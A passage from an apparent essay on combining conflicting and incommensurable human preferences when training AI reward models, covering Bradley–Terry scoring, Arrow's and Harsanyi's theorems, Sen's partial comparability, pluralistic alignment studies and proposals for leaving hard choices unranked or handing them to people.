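The company might fit separate scores for each group and add them, instead of pooling the groups. A group that finds the options incommensurable then loses influence. This consequence follows from the Bradley–Terry formula but is not a published finding.

Suppose 95% of group 1's answers favour staying over going, while group 2's answers split evenly because its members find neither option better. The score gaps are 2.94 and 0, so group 1 alone determines the combined result. This overrides no preference in group 2. But a group can also reach 95% because a local custom settles a hard choice, even if its members think neither option is better, and the custom would then count as much as a firm conviction.

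Group 2 also loses influence over questions on which it does have a preference. Suppose the company asks about staying and two versions of the job abroad, one with more home leave and one with higher pay. Members of group 2 pick the job with more leave over the one with higher pay 95% of the time, but they find both jobs incommensurable with staying and choose between either job and staying at random. The chooser's answers about law, improved law and music had the same pattern. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores for the two jobs are therefore again only 1.32 points apart instead of 2.94.

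Group 1 prefers the job with higher pay 85% of the time, and its answers fit the formula exactly, so its gap is 1.73. When the company adds the scores, higher pay wins by 0.41. If the company had asked only about the two jobs, more leave would have won by 1.21. Group 2 has the firmer preference, but it loses because it also answered questions about a choice it found hard.

The company could stretch group 2's scores to make up for this, but deciding how far to stretch them requires another interpersonal comparison. If a group's answers are random, stretching its scores would only magnify chance differences.

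### Arrow's theorem

Another voting rule might avoid these problems without needing a common unit. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied this possibility in 1951. He allowed a rule to use only people's rankings and ignored the strength of their preferences, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on such a rule:

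- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the rule always produces a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

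Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions if there are more than two options. Majority voting on each pair does not always give a social ordering. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the options stay–compromise–go, compromise–go–stay and go–stay–compromise. Two of the three groups prefer staying to the compromise, two prefer the compromise to going, and two prefer going to staying, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda count always gives an ordering but violates independence. In this example it ties all three options. If a clumsy second draft of the compromise is added and every group ranks it just below the first, staying scores higher than going, although no group has changed its mind about those two.

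Arrow's conclusion still holds if each person has a cardinal utility function, which measures the strength of their preferences, but utilities cannot be compared between people. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* for Amartya Sen's 1998 award in economics, Sen showed how different assumptions about such comparisons affect whether a consistent and non-dictatorial rule exists.

Gârbacea (2026) notes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that the conditions of Arrow's theorem don't carry over directly to language models, because the theorem concerns rankings of separate alternatives, whereas developers fit continuous rewards to probabilities. Writers on AI sometimes overlook this difference. She still concludes that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values. The Borda result makes the link between the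 theorem and language models closer than she suggests, because in the ideal case pooled training ranks a fixed list of replies exactly as a voting rule would.

Arrow also assumed that each individual's ranking is complete, so his theorem does not cover a person who cannot rank law against music. But allowing incomplete rankings does not avoid the theorem, because a rule that accepts them must also accept complete rankings, to which the theorem still applies.

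Letting the social ranking be incomplete does help. For example, the company could rank one option above another only when everyone prefers it. This rule satisfies the other four conditions and keeps the social ranking transitive. But it leaves all three options in the father's case unranked, and a single dissenter can block any ranking. Allan Gibbard found a similar pattern in rules that compare every pair but allow indifference to be intransitive. If such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, some set of people get their way whenever they all agree, and each of them has a veto.

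### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result in 1955. He assumed that the preferences of each individual and of society as a whole over lotteries are complete and satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Society's utility function is then a weighted sum of the individual ones. If society must also find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every individual does, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

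Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Arrow's because it concerns one fixed set of preferences and does not require the social ranking to stay the same when people's other preferences change. Many economists see it as a strong argument for adding utilities. In the father's case, the number k is the relative weight of the two groups, and every positive k satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions, whether staying, the compromise or going ranks highest. So the theorem gives the company a reason to use a weighted sum, but no reason to prefer one set of weights.

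The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. When people's beliefs about uncertain events differ, generally no combined preference can satisfy the theorem's conditions. If the two groups disagreed about how likely the father is to recover, for instance, the company could not rely on Harsanyi's argument.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, dropped the assumption of completeness for both individuals and society. Each person then has a set of utility functions, as in the multi-utility theorem. They proved that, under the Pareto condition and a technical assumption, society also has a set of utility functions, each of which is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set. Society may therefore have many weighted sums instead of the single one in Harsanyi's theorem.

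Suppose the members of group 2 are torn between two ways of valuing the options. One gives staying, the compromise and going scores of 0, 6 and 10, and the other gives them 10, 6 and 0. These orders are opposite, so group 2 does not rank any pair. Group 1 still has scores of 10, 6 and 0. If the company gives the groups equal weight, adding group 1's scores to each of group 2's two sets gives totals of 10, 12 and 10 for the first set and 20, 12 and 0 for the second. The compromise scores higher than going in both cases, so it ranks above going. Staying ties with going in the first case and scores higher in the second, so it ranks above going too. Staying scores lower than the compromise in the first case and higher in the second, so society does not rank those two.

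Society has a more complete ranking here than group 2 does. Danan and colleagues point out that the reverse can also happen, with an incomplete social ranking of options that every individual can rank. Society may even have a complete ranking when no individual does. The company could get a complete ranking by keeping only the sum that uses group 2's scores of 0, 6 and 10. This would still satisfy the Pareto condition, but the company would be settling a hard choice for the members of group 2 that they had not settled themselves, and satisfying the condition does not make that fair to them.

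### Ranking only where the admissible weightings agree

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that writers on social choice had mostly assumed either that people's welfare is fully comparable or that it is not comparable at all. He proposed partial comparability as a middle ground. His example was Nero's burning of Rome. Someone can conclude that total welfare fell without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with each citizen's loss, as long as she rules out weightings on which his gain outweighs the other Romans' combined losses.

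On Sen's approach, the company chooses a range of admissible weightings and ranks one option above another only if it scores higher under all of them. In the father's case, the result depends on the range of k.

| Admissible values of k | Pairs that the company can rank |
|---|---|
| 1 only | Compromise above staying and above going, which tie |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | Compromise above staying and above going |
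| 0.6 to 1.4 | Compromise above going |
| 0.5 to 2 | None |

With the range from 0.8 to 1.25, the company can recommend the compromise without claiming to know exactly how the groups' interests compare. If it allows that either group's unit could be worth twice the other's, it cannot recommend anything. However wide the range is, the company can still rank options when both groups agree on their order. For example, a version of the compromise with worse flights would always rank below the original.

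How many pairs stay unranked also depends on how much support each option has. Suppose many groups each see a gap of one unit between two options but disagree about which is better, and each group's weight can be anything from 0.5 to 2. An option is sure to come out ahead only if its supporters outweigh its opponents even when each supporter has a weight of 0.5 and each opponent a weight of 2, so it needs more than four times as many supporters as opponents. Sen's approach then works like a vote that requires a majority of over 80%, which suits Nero's case but would leave many ordinary disagreements unsettled.

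The method has the same form as Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible rankings for one person, and it raises the same question of which weightings to admit. The company has to tell the woman something even when two options are unranked, and the missing ranking can have two explanations. If there is a fact about how much the decision matters to each group, the company doesn't know it and might narrow the range of weightings by learning more about the groups' lives. If there is no such fact, the options are incommensurable as social policies, even though every individual can rank them.

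### Several acceptable answers in Malaysia

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what choosing a single winner leaves out in a country with several large cultural groups. It cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported keeping privileges based on ethnicity and 48% supported equal treatment. The near-even split hid opposing majorities, with 73% of Malay respondents supporting the privileges and 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supporting equal treatment.

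Chua and colleagues used Malaysian online discussions to write prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three language models each wrote a reply to every prompt. For each prompt, three participants judged whether each reply was acceptable and briefly explained why. They could accept all three replies or none. The final data cover 107 prompts and 20 participants, including people of Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous East Malaysian backgrounds.

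For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted more than one reply. Chua and colleagues call the additional replies "hidden consensus", because a system that kept only the most widely accepted reply would discard them. For a prompt about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, all three participants accepted a reply with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted a reply that weighed moral principle against the demands of a career.

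The ranking of the reply positions also changed with the counting method. Position A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14. But A reached a two-thirds majority on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73, so the three had nearly equal support. Some of A's apparent lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, since 44 prompts had no unique winner.

The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or about 65%. If each judgement had been random and independent, with that same chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The 79% could therefore reflect a general willingness to accept replies rather than a shared view of which ones were good. When Chua and colleagues required all three participants to agree, only 23 prompts, or 21.5%, had more than one accepted reply.

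The study also did not compare ethnic groups or train a reward model. Participants received prompts at random, so the three people who judged a prompt might all come from one group or from three. A Bradley–Terry model gives every reply a score, so it would not discard a popular runner-up. The runner-up disappears later if developers train the language model so strongly that it nearly always produces the top-scoring reply.

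A participant who accepts two replies does not necessarily find them incommensurable, since they may still prefer one or think them equally good. Some cases do not involve values. For example, a question about when Malaysia became independent could be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A fuller answer would give both dates. The study does show that people who could accept more than one reply did so in 70% of cases, and a forced choice between two replies would have recorded a winner each time.

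### The case for aggregating anyway

The usual argument for combining preferences despite these difficulties is that someone will combine them in any case. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* makes this argument about society in general. Institutions take actions that affect everyone, and if they do not choose those actions deliberately, a disorganised process will determine the outcome.

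The argument applies to the careers assistant. If the company refuses to weigh the two groups against each other and trains on whatever comparisons it has, the result will depend on how many annotators came from each group, which replies the model drafted, and whether someone took majority votes before training. All of these affect how much weight each group gets, though nobody chose them for that purpose. Halpern and colleagues see the study of voting rules as a way to state the choice of rule openly and compare the alternatives.

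Gârbacea would rather have models learn each user's preferences. The assistant could then advise the woman by her own values, so her question would not need a common answer. But Gârbacea also wants safety limits that apply to every user, and people from different cultures will disagree about where some of those limits belong, so some questions would still need a common answer even with personalisation.

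The company may need better data to apply its stated rule. With one comparison per annotator, it cannot tell whether people are indifferent or evenly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the number of people of each type. The company could then apply whichever rule it had announced, including one that gives priority to the people who would lose most.

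People can dispute a rule if the company publishes it. If the company announces that it gives both groups the same range, members of group 1 can reply that a father's last years matter more to them than a job matters to group 2, and can ask for a different weight. If the company publishes only a reward model that favours going, they can see that their view lost but not which decision to challenge. However, a published rule is easier for annotators to exploit, and the company would still have no proof that k should be 1.

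## Learning methods that leave some options unranked

The careers assistant ranks law against music because its reward model gives each reply a single score. Researchers have proposed several ways for a system to rank some options and leave others unranked. A good method would distinguish hard choices from easy ones, ties and cases where information is missing. Wang calls this the Identification Problem and argues that no current AI agent solves it.

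### A separate score for each objective

Multi-objective learning keeps a separate score for each objective instead of a single total. The system discards an option if another scores higher on one objective and at least as high on the rest. The remaining options are called Pareto-optimal. In the careers example, law scores 10 for money and 2 for art, improved law 11 and 2, music 2 and 10, and the compromise career 5.8 and 5.8. The system discards law because improved law pays more and offers just as much art. The other three options remain.

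People can supply the scores in different ways. According to Drago and colleagues, some developers ask annotators to compare options separately on each objective, such as which reply is more helpful and which is less harmful. Others give annotators a set of weights and ask which option is better under those weights. This is demanding because annotators have to assign numbers to money and art before they can apply the weights.

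A list of Pareto-optimal options is useful when people will make the final decision. In the liver allocation research that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of policies and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, and transport distances for each. They used the results to identify the Pareto-optimal policies and left the choice among those to policymakers.

Wang objects that the list does not show how its options compare. Some comparisons are easy, as his example of the Holocaust and the cake showed, and others are ties. Wang compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with one of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Both are Pareto-optimal, since a shopper who swaps one for the other gives up either apples or oranges.

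Suppose three shoppers compare a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges. The first values an apple at exactly 1.5 oranges, so each bundle is worth 8.5 oranges to her and she is indifferent. The second finds any rate from 1.4 to 1.6 reasonable. At 1.4 the bundle with more apples is worth 8.2 oranges and the other 8.4, but at 1.6 they are worth 8.8 and 8.6, so he cannot rank them. The third values an apple at 2 oranges and prefers the bundle with more apples, by 10 to 9. The list of Pareto-optimal bundles is the same for all three shoppers.

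The list also grows quickly with the number of objectives. If scores on different objectives are unrelated, the chance that one of two options beats the other on every objective is 50% with two objectives, 6% with five, and 0.2% with ten. A system with ten objectives would leave nearly every pair unranked, including many that nobody finds hard to compare.

Wang accepts that developers use the list only as a filter, but objects that the later steps do not identify hard choices either. A weighted sum ranks every option, and if the developers add nothing, the list stays as it is.

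### An "incomparable" answer for annotators

Developers could ask annotators which choices are hard. Drago and colleagues propose letting an annotator who compares two options answer that she prefers the first, prefers the second, is indifferent, or finds them incomparable. "Incomparable" here means that none of the other answers applies, so it covers all incommensurable options. The proposal covers only answers that come from a conflict between objectives, not from confusion.

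In their model, each option has a hidden score for each objective. Suppose the objectives are money and art, and the first option scores m more than the second for money and a more for art. Each answer then gets a number:

- prefers the first: (m + a)/2
- prefers the second: −(m + a)/2
- indifferent: α
- incomparable: c × |m − a| + β

The constants α and β set how readily the annotator gives the last two answers, and c sets how sensitive she is to conflict. The term |m − a| is large when money strongly favours one option and art strongly favours the other. For more than two objectives, the general formula uses the standard deviation of the differences. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its number divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four numbers. With a single objective and only the first two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

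The table applies the model to the careers, with α = 1, β = 0 and c = 0.1. It multiplies the earlier scores by ten, so that the chooser clearly notices a small raise.

| Options compared | m | a | Prefers the first | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved law and law | 10 | 0 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Law and music | 80 | −80 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |
| Improved law and music | 90 | −80 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |
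| Law with a very large raise and music | 130 | −80 | 98% | under 1% | 2% |

The model predicts that she will prefer law with a small raise to law without one, that the small raise will not help her choose between law and music, and that a very large raise will. A model that assigns each option a single score cannot produce this pattern.

With these settings, she is more likely to prefer the first option than to call the pair incomparable if and only if that option scores higher whether the weight on money is 0.4 or 0.6. The model therefore behaves like the two utility functions that represented her preferences earlier, and c sets how far apart the weights are. If c were 0.5, the weights would be 0 and 1, and an option would have to be better on both money and art to meet this condition.

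The model also partly answers an earlier concern raised by Laitinen and Sahlgren in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*. They point out that parity is not transitive and conclude that training data would have to record it as a feature of pairs, which would make the dataset hugely complex. In the table, the model uses only two scores per career to rank improved law above law and leave music unranked against both. Annotators still have to compare pairs, but developers do not need a label for every pair.

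Training the model is harder than training an ordinary reward model. The penalty for each recorded answer is again the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. If the penalty is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, a learner that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no suitable model has a convex penalty for all four answers. By a suitable model they mean one where the likeliest answer is:

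- a preference, when one option is far better on every objective
- indifference, when the options are equal on every objective
- incomparability, when each option is far better than the other on some objective

If the annotator answers "incomparable" in the careers example, the penalty is close to zero when m is 80 and a is −80, and also when m is −80 and a is 80. Halfway between these points, where m and a are both zero, the penalty is 1.74. The penalty therefore has a ridge between two valleys, and the learner may settle in a valley that is not the lowest.

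In their analysis, this can add an error that does not shrink with more data, and the limit they prove on that error rises with the share of "incomparable" answers. Their procedure finds the best solution for two objectives, but they leave the problem open for three. This may matter less in practice, because the penalty for a large neural network is not convex in its parameters anyway, and developers still train such networks successfully.

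A more serious limit is that Drago and colleagues assume the designer knows the number of objectives, and their guarantees weaken as that number rises. With ten objectives, the model has to be so sensitive to conflict that an option far better on one objective and slightly better on the other nine would probably count as incomparable. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of scores also fit the same answers, so a developer might correctly predict that the chooser cannot rank two careers without learning which of her values conflict.

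The only experiment so far is a small simulation. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares with up to three goals: reaching one corner, reaching the top row and avoiding squares next to obstacles. A simulated expert that followed the model exactly made 5,000 comparisons. With the first two goals, the learned scores closely matched the true ones. With all three, the method wrongly included part of the penalty for obstacles in the scores for the other goals. The simulation shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but it did not test whether people answer as the model predicts.

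Wang thinks most annotators could not reliably tell incomparability from indifference. Drago and colleagues cite experiments that give some support to each side. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict, and a 2022 study found that people who were allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose. These results favour letting annotators decline to choose. But Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that people also defer more when options are similarly attractive, so some annotators who decline may be close to indifferent.

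A company can use the small-improvement test on a sample of pairs to check what its annotators mean. If those who called law and music incomparable respond to the raise the same way as those who called them equally good, the company should treat the two answers as the same, and Wang would be right about those annotators.

### Several reward models with different weights

Wang's own suggestion is a kind of ensemble, a group of models whose outputs a system combines, and it does not require annotators to use a new label. Most ensembles take a vote or an average. In Wang's, each member weights the objectives slightly differently, and the agent prefers an option only if every member ranks it first. If all the members rate two options equal, the agent is indifferent, and if they disagree, it reports a hard choice.

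The idea follows Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare permissible rankings to the members of a jury. For example, two models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on money would rank the careers as the chooser's two utility functions did.

Developers already use ensembles to measure uncertainty. They train several models on different samples of the same data, and the models' outputs tend to differ where data are scarce. More data usually reduces these differences. In Wang's ensemble, the outputs continue to differ however much data the models have, because the developers have deliberately given the models different weights.

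Wang also distinguishes his ensemble from robust optimisation, which assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown, and so looks for decisions that work well across a range of possible weights. Wang assumes that no single set is correct. The calculations can still be much the same, since checking the weights 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same ranking of the careers as checking every weight between them. But a disagreement due to uncertainty is a reason to collect more data, while a disagreement between permissible weightings is not.

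A developer could look for both kinds of disagreement at once by training, say, three models per weight, each on a different sample of the data.

| Models with 0.4 on money | Models with 0.6 on money | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| All favour law | All favour law | Preference for law |
| All favour music | All favour law | Hard choice |
| Disagree among themselves | Disagree among themselves | More data needed |

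This would take six models instead of one. Wang concedes that even his simpler version would probably be slower and more expensive than a single model. He presents it as a conceptual proposal and has not tested it.

The ensemble's main weakness is that its results depend on the weights the developers choose. For the shopper who values an apple at exactly 1.5 oranges, an ensemble with rates of 1.4 and 1.6 would classify a choice as hard when she is merely indifferent. To avoid this, the developers would need to find out whether she has an exact rate before they build the ensemble, which they could do by varying the bundles and noting where she starts and stops hesitating. For liver allocation, they could not take the range of weights from anyone's habits, because the question is which penalties for distance are ethically acceptable.

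### Handing the choice to a person

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise when options are on a par and involve a person. She thinks technology that makes choices for people will spread no matter what anyone decides, so developers should make it as safe and useful as they can. She also argues that machines should not settle hard choices at random. In her view, how the options compare never justifies a coin toss when they are on a par, though it does not rule one out when the machine is uncertain, cannot compare the options or runs into a vague term.

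The person is supposed to settle the choice by making a commitment. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a February 2025 talk in which Chang said that people facing hard choices either commit or drift. If someone commits to Harry, she makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, but if she only drifts into a relationship with him, he is still on a par with Tom and Dick. A machine might predict which commitment a person would make, but on Chang's view only the person can create a new reason for the choice, by committing to it.

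In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview from February 2026, the interviewer suggested that such a machine would decide badly only in hard cases, which are the minority. Chang disagreed and compared the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. This reply is convincing for a careers assistant but less so for a navigation app choosing between two routes, because few people shape their lives by such choices.

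*The Parity Model*, an announcement from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang and a team of engineers and philosophers are building simplified models of this approach. The project has a grant from the British government's research funding body. In one example, a recruitment system alerts the hiring committee when two candidates are on a par, and the committee members say which values matter most for the job. Their answer decides between the candidates and adjusts the algorithm for later cases. The team is also developing an app that identifies whether a user faces a hard choice, sets out the values at stake and asks what she might commit to. The announcement does not report any results.

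Handing choices to people takes time. Wang argued that a self-driving car that stops at every hard choice may be useless or dangerous. Even where speed is not critical, there can be too many choices for people to review. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) mentions content moderation, where free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy can conflict. Suppose a platform handles ten million posts a day, 1% of them are hard, and a person needs two minutes for each hard one. The platform would need more than 400 full-time reviewers to handle them. In the Cherwell interview, Chang accepted that her solution would be expensive but said it was necessary for alignment.

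When a choice affects several people, it is also unclear who should decide. The client of a careers assistant can commit to music because it is her own life, but a hiring committee's commitment mainly affects the candidates. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, extend Chang's idea to groups and argue that hard choices then become political, because the people involved have different interests and unequal power. Another difficulty arises if the recruitment system learns one committee's decision to value leadership, because later applicants will then face a weight that the committee chose for a different vacancy.

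Laitinen and Sahlgren object that robots cannot create reasons by committing themselves. Chang agrees, which is why she wants a person to make the commitment. But Laitinen and Sahlgren also doubt that designers or users can do this for a robot that acts autonomously. A designer could commit to some values in advance, but she wouldn't yet know which hard choices the robot will face.

### Whether language models recognise hard choices

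A language model can already classify the dilemma of Sartre's student as a hard choice and generate an explanation. Wang does not count this as identifying a hard choice, because he thinks the model is predicting text and has no stake in the options. He argues that even if we judge models purely by their behaviour, no study has shown that they can tell incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones.

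The available tests mostly measure indecision, and incommensurability is only one of its possible causes. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models the option of tossing a coin in moral dilemmas. The models expressed indecision very rarely, and significantly less often than human respondents. This suggests that models often choose an option where people hesitate. But someone may toss a coin because two patients have equally strong claims, because their claims cannot be ranked, or because she does not want to be responsible for the outcome.

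*CLASH* (2025) tested models on high-stakes dilemmas in which some of the human decisions were clear-cut and others ambivalent. No model did well on both kinds. Models that reasoned at length before answering were generally better than other models of the same family on clear-cut cases and worse on ambivalent ones. The exception was Claude-4 Sonnet, which became more accurate on all the ambivalent cases when it reasoned first. Ambivalence is closer to incommensurability than a coin toss is, but a person can also be ambivalent because she is unsure of the facts. Newer models have replaced the ones in both tests, so the results may not hold for current systems.

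A model may avoid choosing without having recognised a hard choice. *D2VBench* (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas with a fixed set of possible actions. In a sample of 100 replies that matched none of these actions, 62% passed the decision to formal channels such as the police or the courts, and the other 38% made general moral statements without practical steps. These replies look more like caution or vagueness than a judgement that the options cannot be ranked.

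The forum post *An incommensurability benchmark?* asks how researchers could measure whether models are getting better at handling incommensurable values, but it reports no test. Researchers could start with the small-improvement test, giving the model separate answers for "equally good" and "neither is better, and they are not equal". If a model labelled law and music incommensurable but then chose a slightly improved version of law over music, its choice would contradict its label. A model might pass only by imitating how people talk about well-known examples, so the test would also need unfamiliar options.

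### Choosing among the unranked options

Spizzirri argues that a system that keeps a list of Pareto-optimal options only postpones the hard choice between them, because it must eventually act on one. It can use a hidden weighting, which puts the values back on a common scale. It can pick arbitrarily, which he thinks gives up the claim to be aligned with human values. Or it can ask a person each time, which does not scale and produces more choices whose meaning is unclear.

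An assistant can pick one option without weighting the values involved. If it recommends a career in music to one client, it may have given money a weight below 0.5, or it may have chosen at random. But if it always recommends the better-paid career when it cannot rank two, it would put money first for thousands of clients, and Spizzirri's objection is right in those cases.

The careers assistant can often leave the choice to the client. It can show her the improved legal job, music and the compromise, explain how they differ, and leave out the original legal job. The assistant does not have to interpret her choice unless the company uses it for training. This approach works when there is time and it is clear whose choice it is.

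When there is no time to ask, the system can choose at random. Wang points out that this is fast, uses few resources and is perhaps fairer than other methods, and he accepts it for small choices such as which of two holidays to take. If the people the system serves would accept either option, both are consistent with their values, so a random choice between them can still be aligned.

Random choice also has problems. If the assistant picks with equal probability between a legal job and a music career, adding a second, nearly identical legal job raises the chance of a legal career from a half to two thirds. An agent that makes several choices in a row also has to remember what it has turned down, or it could be exploited by the money pump. Wang agrees with Chang that tossing a coin often seems wrong for serious choices like the student's.

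A system could also revise its own objectives until it prefers one option. Wang says an agent resolves a hard choice only if it forms a preference through deliberation, without learning new facts, so tossing a coin or switching off the ensemble does not count. He calls the inability of AI agents to resolve hard choices in this way the Resolution Problem. Some systems can already adjust their own rewards to a limited extent, but they do so within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. Wang knows of no technology that lets an agent change its objectives as people change their desires.

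Suppose the careers assistant narrowed its range of weights on money from 0.4–0.6 to 0.55–0.6. It would then rank law above music, using only weights its developers had accepted. But it would also rank improved law above the compromise, a pair it had previously left unranked. Settling one client's choice would therefore change its advice to other clients who had not asked for a change.

Wang lists several risks of letting an agent revise its objectives within limits. The agent may be hard to keep within those limits, and the line between limited and unlimited revision may be difficult to draw. Its decisions would be harder to explain, because its objectives could have changed since anyone last checked. People may also want to reserve some choices between values for themselves, even if a machine could make them.

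Wang's main argument in favour concerns accountability. A random choice breaks the link between an agent's internal states and its actions, so it partly releases the agent from responsibility. If AI agents should be accountable for their hard choices, they may need to resolve them by deliberation. Wang admits that most philosophers seem to doubt that AI agents can be accountable, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

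The case for self-revision is weak when an assistant advises people about their own lives. When Sartre's student resolves his choice by deliberating, he decides what sort of person to be. If the careers assistant revised its objectives to favour law, the client would still have no preference between law and music. But she would have a firm recommendation, and she might take it as evidence that law was better for her if she did not know how the assistant had reached it.

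## Serving several cultures without a single ranking

The company behind the careers assistant had to decide how much each group's scores should count before it could add up two groups' preferences. It could avoid that decision by no longer giving everyone the same ranking. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues named three aims for models that serve people with different values. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable, means presenting the range of reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means answering from an outlook that someone has chosen. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does.

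### One question under three aims

The woman with the ailing father and the job offer abroad would get different help under each aim. An assistant built for Overton pluralism would set out the cases for staying, for going and for spending half of each year at home. It would not have to rank them, so this aim suits incommensurable options well. But its developers would have to decide which answers are reasonable. They would presumably leave out breaking off contact with the father. Whether to include a nursing home is harder to decide, because it is an ordinary arrangement in some countries and a disgrace in others. The aim also suits advice better than action, since an agent acting for her must either accept or decline the job.

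A steerable assistant would need an outlook before it could advise her. It might advise her to stay if she asked what Confucian ethics expects of a daughter, and to go if she asked how to make the most of her talents. This works when she chooses the outlook, but if the company infers one from her passport or language, the assistant may base its advice on values she has rejected.

Suppose 60% of people in her country would stay and 40% would go. An assistant built for distributional pluralism would recommend staying in 60% of conversations. That would help a researcher simulate a survey, but the woman's advice would depend on chance. The assistant could instead tell her both percentages, though these would not show how many people found the choice hard.

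Ordinary training exaggerates small differences in score, which works against the distributional aim. With β at 5, a model that starts equally likely to give either recommendation would end up recommending staying about 88% of the time.

### A reward model for each group

The company could fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons and use the one that matches the client. Opposite preferences in two groups would no longer cancel out. If the company does not know who belongs to which group, it can fit a mixture of reward models. It guesses which annotators belong together, fits a model to each cluster, moves each annotator to the model that best predicts her choices, and repeats the last two steps. The clusters need not match any culture and might instead separate people who like short replies from people who like long ones.

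MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses such a mixture to train one language model to maximise the reward of whichever group gets the least. This method still needs a common unit, even though it doesn't add rewards across groups, because it has to compare them to find the group with the least.

The table applies the rule to the father's case, using the earlier scores and adding the option of spending eight months a year at home.

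| | Stay | Eight months at home | Six months at home | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Lower score | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Lower score if group 2's scores double | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Lower score if group 2's scores rise by 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

Six months wins on the original scores, eight months wins if the company doubles group 2's scores, and staying wins if it adds 10 to them. Neither change affects what anyone prefers. The rule is therefore even more demanding than a weighted sum, whose winner stays the same when a constant is added to all of one group's scores.

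The company could set each group's average score to zero, but this favours groups whose members answer consistently. Suppose group 1 picks staying over going 95% of the time, which gives scores of 1.47 for staying and −1.47 for going. Group 2 picks going 60% of the time, which gives −0.20 for staying and 0.20 for going. The lower of the two groups' scores is −0.20 if she stays and −1.47 if she goes, so staying wins. As when the company added separate scores, group 2 loses influence because its members disagree or find the choice hard, even if they care just as much.

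Another method from 2024, by Ramesh and colleagues, compares training penalties instead of rewards and concentrates on the group whose answers the model predicts worst. These penalties are on a common scale, but they measure how predictable people are. If the members of a group choose at random because the options are incommensurable, the average penalty cannot fall below 0.69. For a group that gives the same answer 95% of the time, it can fall to 0.20. So the first group could keep looking worst off however well the model served it.

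### Steering a reward model towards a country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models for seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The method further trains a general reward model on comparisons that people from one country made in the PRISM dataset. It first drops the comparisons on which the general model already agrees with the annotators, because they add little information about the country. To limit the influence of mistakes and extreme views, it then gives a comparison less weight the more strongly the general model disagrees with the annotator. At the basic setting, a comparison counts for 37% of its full weight if the general model scores the rejected reply one point higher than the chosen one, and for 5% if the gap is three points.

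The researchers measured how often each country's model correctly predicted the choices of people from that country whose answers it had not seen. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Average accuracy, older starting model | Average accuracy, newer starting model |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Further training on all the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
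| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Dropping and weighting | 62.7% | 61.4% |

The largest gain over ordinary further training was nearly 7 points, for Mexico with the older model. The average gain was 0.6 points, or 1.3 after the researchers tuned the settings. With the newer model, the full method did worse than ordinary training, so its promise depends mostly on which model it is applied to.

The models were much worse at predicting what was distinctive about a country. On comparisons where a country's annotators disagreed with the older general model, the tuned method was right only 28.7% of the time, barely more than the 27.4% for ordinary training. Training only on these comparisons, without weights, raised this figure to 63.0%. But a model trained this way learns only how Mexicans, for example, differ from others, not what they usually prefer, and its accuracy on all comparisons fell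 to 46.9%, which is worse than guessing.

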